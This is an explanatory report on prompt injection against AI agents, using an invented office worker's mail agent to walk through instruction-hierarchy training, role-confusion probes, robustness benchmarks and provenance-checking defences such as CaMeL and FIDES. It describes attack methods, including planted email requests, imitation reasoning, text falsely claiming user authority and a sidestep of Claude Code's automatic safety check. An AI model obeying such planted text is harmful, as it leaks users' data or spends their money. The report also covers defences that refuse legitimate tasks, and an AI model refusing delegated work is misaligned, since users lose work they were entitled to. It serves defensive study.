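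Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats across the whole protocol and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that if someone has manipulated what the agent reads before signing, valid signatures do not ensure that the purchase reflects what the user wanted. This conclusion also applies to Dana's printer.

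### What identity contributes

Logs are more accurate when the agent has its own identity. If the agent borrows Dana's login, the log shows that Dana sent the price file. With a separate identity, the log shows that her mail agent sent it on her behalf, which gives her company a reason to look at what the agent had read. The company can only do that if it has also kept a record of the emails and files that went into the agent's context.

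Signed mandates provide stronger evidence, but it may not favour the user. If Dana disputes the $149 charge, the merchant can prove that she approved a ceiling of $150 and that the purchase met her terms. The mandates do not record the false claim that led the agent to the more expensive offer.

Separate credentials also let a company shut off one agent without locking its user out. AWS and SANS staff advise revoking credentials and suspending sessions as soon as something goes wrong. Revoking the right credential depends on good records, as Cline found when it deleted the wrong npm token. Revocation can't recall a file that a stranger has already received.

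Login tokens are probably most useful for limiting what an agent can do. To summarize Dana's inbox, her agent needs permission to read mail but not to send it. If the agent had held a read-only token, the mail service would have blocked it from sending the price file, even if the model had followed the stranger's email. The agent would need a second token to send the figures to Priya, preferably one that allows mail only to her.

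## Experiments on whether models can tell who is speaking

A read-only token would stop Dana's agent from sending the price file, but some of her tasks require both access to outside email and permission to send mail. In those tasks, the model itself has to distinguish the stranger's request from hers. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by attacking them and by examining the numbers a model computes as it reads.

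### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

A model's main evidence about who is speaking is the role tag, the marker around each message. People once typed these labels by hand, putting "User:" and "Assistant:" in a prompt so that the model would answer a question instead of adding more questions. Developers later replaced the typed labels with special markers that only their software can insert. The stranger who emails Dana therefore controls only the text inside the tool tag and can't put his words under a genuine user tag.

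A tag alone doesn't make a model prioritize a message, so developers train models to give some tags priority over others. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's more recent training for the same purpose and write the rule as a calculation. It starts with the set of all possible responses and works down from the most trusted role. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that the next role's instructions permit, then

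new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if at least one response is in both sets, and *B* otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless doing so would break a higher-ranking one. If the system message says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

Read literally, this rule would not protect Dana. She asked for a summary and the stranger asked for the price file. An agent can do both, so the requests do not conflict and the rule would not block the stranger's request. In their prompt injection tests, however, Guo and colleagues count obeying a malicious tool result as a failure. That is closer to OpenAI's published rule, which gives tool results no authority unless someone delegates it.

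### Training on easy tasks with hard conflicts

Each task in Guo and colleagues' dataset has a high-ranking instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi" or keep a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the response complied. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure probably comes from the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. A program grades the responses because the model being trained could learn to fool a model used as the judge.

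Each task also has an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. A second model, with no safety guardrails, acts as the attacker and fills the slot during training.

1. The attacker writes a message meant to make the model in training break the high-ranking instruction.
2. Software inserts the message, runs the model and tells the attacker whether the response passed.
3. The attacker revises its message and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
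4. The model in training answers the final version several times. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses that passed more likely in future.

A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password described in the system message as not confidential. When they left these out, the model refused far more often, and its average helpfulness score fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

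They trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The first four rows of the table give the share of cases in which the model obeyed the right instruction.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
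| Science questions answered correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Chats in which graders preferred it to OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

None of the training tasks involved an agent with an email account, so the result on the internal injection test suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of known attacks. But the attacks in that test were fixed, and the gain on the public test was only three points.

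Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attacks. A bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, went to those who succeeded. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 percent, even though they made more attempts against the trained one (an average of 52 per task, compared with 33 against the original). Having the same model review each response for violations lowered the rate to 7.1 percent. The tasks resembled the "kiwi" and PIN tasks, so these figures don't measure how often an email would hijack an agent.

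In a last test, Guo and colleagues froze the finished defender and trained an attacking model against it. The attacks rarely worked at first, but their success rate rose steadily with training.

### Reading the role inside the model

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined what happens inside a model when the tag and the wording indicate different speakers. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small, separate classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities. The probe in this study gave probabilities for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's visible reply, and its private reasoning (the working that many models write before they answer).

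Ye and colleagues trained the probe on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in each of the five tags in turn. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only what the tag changed. Training on ordinary conversations would not have worked, because user messages tend to contain questions and the probe could have learned to recognise those.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b about gardening, and looked at the passages the model had written as private reasoning.

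| Tags around the conversation | Average probability of "reasoning" for those passages |
|---|---|
| The correct ones | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

Removing the tags or replacing them with the wrong ones made almost no difference. The text's style was enough for the probe to classify it as reasoning.

In the test more relevant to Dana, Ye and colleagues used 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. They put text that users had written under tool tags, where a stranger's email would be. The probe still gave this text a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool text. When style and tag conflicted, style influenced the result much more.

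### From confusion to obedience

An attacker can exploit a model that mistakes text imitating its reasoning for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues planted a request to upload a file of secrets in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The request alone succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 percent. When they added imitation reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent on every model.

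They also tried the method in chat, on 313 harmful requests that models normally refuse. It worked almost as often with absurd reasons (60 percent) as with plausible ones (63 percent). When another model rewrote the passages in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

Ordinary prompt injection imitates the user instead. Ye and colleagues kept one planted command fixed and wrote 212 frames for it, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. They ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. The agent obeyed the command in 2 percent of attempts in the lowest group and 70 percent in the highest. Frames that claimed to come from the user made up 24 percent of the total but all of the top 5 percent on the probe's scale. An unsupported claim worked in much the same way in Trail of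 Bits' audit of Comet, where the assistant accepted a page's statement that the user had authorised sharing her data.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe can show that information is present in the hidden states without showing that the model uses it to choose an action. The link between the probe's score and attack success makes it more likely that the model does use it, but a frame that makes a command look like user text might also make it persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that the score still predicted success among frames that claimed the same role. Changing the hidden states directly while leaving the text alone would be a stronger test of cause, but neither experiment did this.

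An 85 percent reading means the hidden state resembles those the probe learned to associate with a tag. The model may keep another record of the tag somewhere this probe doesn't detect. Ye and colleagues write about what the model "believes", which is more than a classifier can establish.

They also conclude that current models resist injections by memorising known attacks rather than by perceiving roles. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. They probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest models available in late 2026 may differ. Guo and colleagues' result is some evidence against the conclusion, since training on simple conflicts improved resistance to attacks not included in the training. Such training may strengthen role perception without making it reliable. Running the probes on GPT-5-Mini before and after that training would help settle this.

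Better role perception would solve only part of Dana's problem, because Priya's email and the stranger's both carry the tool tag. If Dana had delegated a task to Priya, even a model that read every tag perfectly would need information beyond the tags to act on Priya's email alone.

### The same statement from two sources

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether models distinguish between sources at this finer level. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next tool and fill in two of the tool's inputs, for a total of 1,350 decisions. A policy in the prompt specifies which sources may determine these decisions, allowing current user requests and trusted current records, for example, but not outside notes or out-of-date records.

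The main test compared two runs of each decision. Both runs had the same sentence added at the same place in the context, but one labelled its source as trusted and the other as untrusted. Some of the added sentences support the correct action, and others compete with it. In one task, for example, the correct tool is the one for exchanging an item, but the added sentence says to cancel the order. The table gives the pooled results for five open-weight models, the largest of which was Llama-3.3-70B.

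| Added sentence | Wrong when labelled trusted | Wrong when labelled untrusted | Action differed between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct action | 5.7% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Competes with it | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

The 5.4 percent is the share of decisions that changed when only the label changed, not an attack success rate. A model that ignored sources would score zero. Most of the changes were improvements. Switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0 percent of the decisions and made 1.2 percent incorrect.

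The error rates are a better measure of how well the models kept unauthorised text out of their decisions. The models were wrong 6.7 percent of the time with no added sentence and 9.5 percent of the time with a competing sentence labelled as untrusted. They discounted untrusted text, but not fully. Models also differed widely in how often the label changed their action, which happened in 0.8 percent of competing cases for Qwen3-4B and 15.0 percent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

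Untrusted text has more influence when the proper evidence is missing. In a baggage task, the user authorised two bags, but an old saved preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's statement, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. This pattern, in which the model answered wrongly only when the unauthorised text was present and the proper evidence was missing, appeared in 2.4 percent of such comparisons across four models.

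Stating the policy in the prompt cut errors caused by untrusted competing sentences from 14.9 to 9.5 percent on average. The effect ranged from a drop of 20.8 to 2.7 percent for Mistral-Small-3.2 to no improvement for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The audit measures how models respond to a label written in plain words. It doesn't test whether they can work out a text's source from the channel it arrived through, which matters because a real attacker could write "trusted" in his own email. The tasks also deliberately include conflicting evidence, so the rates don't predict how often agents go wrong in use. Some of the judgments were hard for people too. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample of the evidence as authorised or not, their consensus matched the original labels 78.9 percent of the time.

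### Robustness figures from 2026

The best commercial models have become much harder to hijack in standard tests. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs a prompt injection benchmark that counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works. The July results in the table come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The December results come from Gray Swan's new public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

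| Model | Results published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

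The two sets may not use identical attacks, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between 2 and 94 percent is too large to explain that way, and it matters to a company choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' email.

OpenAI reported on 7 October that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones, in which the planted text arrives through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect attacks are the relevant ones for Dana, and nearly 3 in 100 of them succeeded.

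Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (its published safety report on the model) contains the most optimistic result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and that figure assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

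A low attack success rate in a test may not predict how a system handles attacks the test didn't include. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Auto Mode in Claude Code, where an automatic safety check replaces the developer's approval of each command. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00 percent. In August, the researcher Johann Rehberger designed an attack for Auto Mode that worked in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. Chance can't explain the difference, given the firm's 720 runs. Rehberger used an attack that the firm's test didn't contain.

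His planted material did not include instructions to do anything harmful. A user asked the agent to summarize his website, and the site's responses made each of the agent's next steps seem reasonable, until the agent's own script loaded a file he had supplied. Training a model to reject instructions from tools would therefore not clearly help. It would not clearly help against Choi and colleagues' false records either, for the same reason.

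Attackers who adapt have succeeded before against models with high benchmark scores. Ye and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, for the finding that human attackers routinely reached a 100 percent success rate against models with near-perfect scores. More recently, the security vendor PromptArmor has claimed successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon in long office tasks. But PromptArmor also calls its *FrontierBreach* the only known benchmark to have achieved this, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5 percent.

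### A hundred attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 100, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. It reaches 50 percent after 69 attempts. If *p* is 0.2 percent, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance over 100 attempts is about 18 percent.

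Several published results can be used to check the assumption of independence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
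|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, most likely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeed on one of 100 tasks and never on the other 99, the average success rate is 1 percent after one attempt per task and still 1 percent after 100. Real settings can be uneven too, as with Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

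Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person who sees why an attack failed can improve the next one, whereas the formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first. And if a stranger sends the same email to 100 employees whose agents use the same model, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together, so an email that works on Dana's agent will probably work on many of the others.

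Repeated attempts can also help defenders. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice the early attempts. This works only if the attacker has to practise on that company's system and can't use the same model through his own account.

The meaning of a published success rate also depends on what it counts. Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 in its browser extension succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with its newer safeguards, compared with 8.0 percent for the model alone. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the rate is a share of all attacks, so the successes could have been spread over most of the environments or concentrated in a few. In May 2026, VentureBeat compared what the large developers publish and found that Anthropic showed how success grows with repeated attempts,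 while OpenAI gave a single score and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

### Why a low rate is not permission

A low attack success rate is useful because it raises the attacker's costs, makes mass attacks less profitable, and protects users in tasks where nobody has set up a better defense. Reducing the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts from 20 percent to 2 percent would prevent most of the successful attacks of the kind tested.

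A model's resistance to attacks differs from an authorization rule. A read-only token protects Dana's price file from changes on every attempt, however well the stranger writes. If the agent can send mail and 1 attack in 500 succeeds against its model, the stranger may get the file that one time despite having no right to it.

The rate also doesn't measure how often a model ignores instructions it should follow. A model that ignored all text from tools would have a perfect injection score, but it would fail Dana when she told it to follow the travel office's page. Guo and colleagues had to train specifically against overrefusal for a similar reason. An injection score is much more informative alongside a measure of how often the agent follows instructions the user did delegate.

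### Whether training can remove the weakness

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that models can tell instructions from data, because training a model to prefer some text, or marking other text as data, imposes a distinction on a system that only predicts the next token. He thinks these methods are worth using because they make attacks harder, but he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which caused about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare.

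One reply, based on measured progress, is that a weakness can become manageable without disappearing. Anthropic cut the 15-attempt attack success rate from 5.5 to 2.0 percent in a single model generation. Developers are also automating the search for new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained by self-play, that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses and make later models more robust. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes in the US and UK, used a large public competition to study indirect injection.

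These two positions are more compatible than they sound. David C claims that nobody can guarantee a rate of zero, and a fall from 5.5 to 2.0 percent doesn't contradict him. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. But David C's argument doesn't prove that the rate must stay high enough to matter. A model that predicts the next token could still represent sources cleanly, and Ye and colleagues treat designing such a model as an open problem.

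For now, evidence from adaptive attackers supports his caution. Zico Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, warned at the launch of its tracker that attackers have started using long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions. If Ye and colleagues are right about style, training models on examples of those passages will help until attackers find another style that works.

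## Systems that check the origin of an action before it runs

Even a well-trained model may sometimes follow instructions in a stranger's email. Several research groups therefore put ordinary software between the model and its tools. Before a tool call runs, the software checks where the parts of the call came from, such as the choice of tool or the account number in a payment. It refuses the call if an important part came from someone with no authority to supply it. Browsers do something similar when they record which site triggered a request, but an agent's software has to build that record itself.

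### A plan made before reading anything

The best-known of these systems is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). According to *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), its main parts are two models and an interpreter (a program that runs other programs).

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It has not read any emails or web pages, so nothing in them can influence the plan.
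2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools that it names.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter attaches an origin label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
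5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the call's inputs against a policy.

Suppose Dana asks for a summary of her inbox. The program reads the emails, passes them to the quarantined model and shows her the result. The stranger's request for the price file may well affect the quarantined model's output, but that model cannot open files and the program has no step that sends mail, so the stranger can at most spoil the summary.

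### Paying the Acme invoice

The labels matter more when the task involves an action. In an invented case, Dana tells her agent, "Pay the Acme invoice, at most 500 euros." Acme has emailed her an invoice for 320 euros. Her company also keeps a register of suppliers' bank accounts, which only the finance team can edit. The privileged model sees Dana's sentence and the list of tools, and writes this plan:

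1. Find the latest Acme invoice in Dana's mail.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the amount due.
3. Look up Acme's account number in the supplier register.
4. If the amount is no more than 500 euros, pay it to that account.

The company's policy allows a payment only if the plan includes one. The account number must come from Dana's request or the register. The amount may come from an invoice, but it must not exceed the limit Dana set. The table traces three versions of the payment.

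| | Genuine payment | Account number from an email | False amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the payment step | Dana's request | Dana's request | Dana's request |
| Amount and its origin | €320, invoice | €320, invoice | €499, invoice |
| Origin of the account number | Supplier register | Email | Supplier register |
| Outcome | Paid | Blocked | Paid |

The middle case could arise if the privileged model planned to take the account number from the invoice, which usually includes one, instead of from the register. A fraudster then sends Dana a convincing invoice in Acme's name with his own account number. The quarantined model extracts the number correctly, and the interpreter labels it as coming from an email. The policy doesn't accept account numbers from emails, so the payment fails even if the software doesn't recognise the email as fraudulent.

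In the last case, somebody has changed the amount on the invoice from 320 to 499 euros. The amount still comes from the invoice, as the policy allows, and is below Dana's limit, so every check passes and her company overpays by 179 euros. The labels correctly record where the number came from, but not whether it is true. Dana's signed limit of $150 had the same weakness when her agent bought the more expensive printer.

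The policy still limits the damage. The money goes to Acme's real account, so a false amount would mainly benefit a dishonest supplier, and the overpayment cannot exceed 180 euros. The company could improve on this by comparing the invoice with its purchase order. It could also ban amounts that come from email, but then the agent couldn't pay the genuine invoice either. Similarly, the strictest version of CaMeL stopped all of Choi and colleagues' false records, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks with it.

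### How labels combine

Tools often return values that the agent then combines, so the software needs a rule for labelling the result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a simple one for FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. Combined data is no more trusted than its least trusted input. If *T* means trusted, *U* means untrusted and ⊔ means "combined with", then

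*T* ⊔ *T* = *T*, and *T* ⊔ *U* = *U* ⊔ *U* = *U*.

If the agent multiplies the trusted quantity in the company's own order by an untrusted unit price from a supplier's email, the total is untrusted.

FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. Only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If Dana and Priya may read the price file, and Dana, Priya and Tom may read a set of meeting notes, then only Dana and Priya may read a document that combines the two.

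Costa and colleagues build two policies on these labels. The first allows an action with real consequences only if trusted data led to it, and the second allows information to go only to people permitted to read it. The stranger's request for Dana's price file would violate both, because his untrusted email led to the action and he is not permitted to read the file. The second policy would not stop him from influencing the agent, but it would keep the file from him.

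A model reads its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably tell which passages affected its answer. FIDES therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read. After an agent has read one outside email, FIDES treats all its later decisions as untrusted, including the ones Dana asked for.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted values from the main model. If Dana asks the agent to send her last three emails to Priya, the main model sees only a placeholder for each email's text. It can pass these placeholders to the mail tool, which sends the emails' text. The choice of tool and recipient remains trusted, although the message is not. If Dana wants a summary, a quarantined model writes it and the software stores it behind another placeholder. An email could still cause that model to write an empty or misleading summary.

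Some tasks require the main model to use information from the text. For example, Dana might ask the agent to add a meeting to her calendar if an email proposes one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no. An attacker can make that answer false, but one bit is too small to contain an instruction. A policy can therefore let the main model act on the answer, and the quarantined model then fills in the meeting's details.

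Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can block forbidden direct transfers of data, but they do not claim that it stops every leak. If an agent emails Priya only when a secret figure is above a certain value, someone who can see whether the email went out learns something about the figure. Preventing this would require blocking many ordinary actions once the agent had read anything confidential.

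### What the protection costs

Most of these systems use the same benchmark, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built to measure security and usefulness together. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and online banking. Its 97 user tasks include paying a bill saved in a file, and its 27 attacker goals include sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

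40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

Later versions have more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a model as the judge because the planted text might influence it too. They report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often attacks succeed.

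Two groups have run CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with their own systems. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, used two OpenAI models, and Li and colleagues used one Alibaba model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed without attack, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% → 0% | 79% → 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17% → 0% | 73% → 48% |
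| Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but with each model the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 49 seconds per task with CaMeL, compared with about 5 seconds for the unprotected agent. Both groups had an interest in showing that CaMeL has serious drawbacks, but their results agree closely.

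Wang and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. Its tasks are longer, and the agent must change its plan and sometimes follow helpful instructions from third parties, as *StepGuard* (2026) explains. CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues think CaMeL's rules on data were probably too strict for open-ended work. The agent may also have scored zero because CaMeL was not adapted enough to the benchmark.

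CaMeL's perfect security score does not extend to every kind of attack. Li and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-max on MCPTox, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions, and found that 12.3 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 38.1 percent without a defence. This is probably because the planner has to read the descriptions before it can choose a tool, so an attacker who writes one can still reach the planner even when emails are kept away from it.

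Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off but the placeholders kept, 21 attacks succeeded. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
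| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows how severely labels restrict an ordinary agent that reads everything. Placeholders recover much of the loss except in the travel tasks. There, the policies allowed most of the tools anyway, and GPT-4o often used the placeholders wrongly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68 percent.

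Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the agent's later decisions untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. The user delegated authority to the file, but the policies cannot record that.

The zero also depends on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data and counted attacks. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks to work from. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, because those never affected a tool call, though such attacks would matter to someone who relies on a falsified summary.

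### What the 2026 designs accept as authorization

Newer systems are designed to keep the protection while letting the agent complete more tasks. They differ mainly in what counts as proof that the user or the company wanted an action.

In AuthGraph, a system by Wang and colleagues, a planning model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down which tools the task should need and which source should supply each important input. A second model reads the agent's run, including any planted text, and records what the agent did. Wang and colleagues accept that planted text may mislead this second model, so AuthGraph compares its record with the plan and checks the source of each input in the tools' original output.

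In the AuthGraph paper's example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. An attacker has planted a false flight code in a hotel listing. A check on tool names alone would allow the flight booking, because the task requires a flight. AuthGraph's plan specifies that the flight code must come from the flight search. The false code appears only in the hotel search results, so AuthGraph blocks the booking.

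Some tasks cannot be planned fully in advance. If Dana asks her agent to answer urgent emails, the planner can't choose every step before the agent reads them. It marks a point for replanning and lists the tools allowed there. After the agent has read the emails, the planner writes the next steps, and software rejects any that use an unlisted tool. The planner has read untrusted text by then, so an attacker can influence how it uses the listed tools. AuthGraph also excludes requests such as "do what the email says" from its guarantees, because the user has chosen to trust the email and is responsible for limiting what the agent may do on its instructions.

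With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40 to 1 percent, while task completion fell from 79 to 76 percent. On AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 39 to 2 percent and completion from 53 to 51 percent. Completion can fall further with a weaker model. With GPT-4o mini, it fell from 50 to 37 percent on AgentDyn. AuthGraph also uses models to judge doubtful cases, so it gives less certainty than a fixed rule. It would still pay the false 499 euros in Dana's case, because Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that corrupt the source the plan expects.

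ToolFence labels each input to a tool as attested, derived, or free. An attested value must match the user's request or a trusted record. A derived value must come from a named field in a named tool's output. The model may choose a free value, such as the wording of a reply. For Dana's invoice, the payment limit would be attested, the amount derived from the invoice, and the payment reference free.

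A model writes these labels from the request and a reviewed list of tools, so hostile tool descriptions cannot change them. Ordinary software then checks each call and limits how often the agent may use a permission, which prevents an attacker from getting the same payment made twice. If the agent needs a tool that the labels don't cover, a separate model decides whether the task requires it.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2 percent to zero, while the share of tasks completed fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent. It did less well on AgentLAB, where the attacker leads the agent through a series of reasonable-looking steps. There, 29.4 percent of attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3 percent. This was the best result among the 11 defences Li and colleagues tested with this model, including their own.

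*AgentCap* issues a separate permission for each tool call, based on a policy that developers write beforehand. The policy lists what the agent may use each tool for and which inputs need a trusted source. A payee fails this check if its account number appears only in untrusted text, but the payment may go ahead if the number also appears in the user's request. This prevents an attacker from blocking a genuine payment by mentioning the right account in an email, which simpler rules would allow.

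With GPT-5.4, the system reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 33.2 percent to zero, but the task completion rate also fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 45.6 to 5.1 percent and task completion by 3.1 points. Some of the remaining attacks changed only the agent's written answer, while others used unlabelled fields or inputs that the policy didn't protect. The developers wrote each policy before running the tests, but after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A company that can't predict its employees' requests as well may have to accept either more gaps in its policies or more refusals.

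*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts authorisation only from declarations by the operator who runs the agent and approvals recorded by the host software, not from a model's judgement of what the user has authorised. An approval covers only the exact inputs shown at the time, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. A claim in a document that the user has already approved something has no effect. In one test, a planted memory file claimed that the user had given permanent approval for refunds. AGATE refused the call when the operator had not declared the refund tool.

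AGATE's check on data is weaker. It stores short fragments of text from outside sources and looks for them in later calls. In a mailbox test with a dummy deletion tool, it blocked a request to delete messages permanently because the request contained copied text. The agent then rewrote the inputs, and AGATE allowed the second request. The test shows that searching for copied text is a poor substitute for labeling data. FIDES would still have treated the rewritten inputs as untrusted because the model had read the outside text.

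Matching text also blocks legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and in six of them AGATE refused at least one call. Five of the eight refusals involved legitimate reuse of a file's content, and two happened because files had similar names. The agent may have finished some of these tasks another way, but they did not measure how many it completed.

| Design | What it accepts as authorization | Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with defence | Ordinary tasks completed |
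|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph | A plan made from the request and tool list | GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
| ToolFence | Labels on each input, made from the request | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| *AgentCap* | The developer's policy, with trusted sources for protected inputs | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | Down 7.2 points |
| AGATE | The operator's declarations and recorded approvals | Several | No comparable rate | Not measured |

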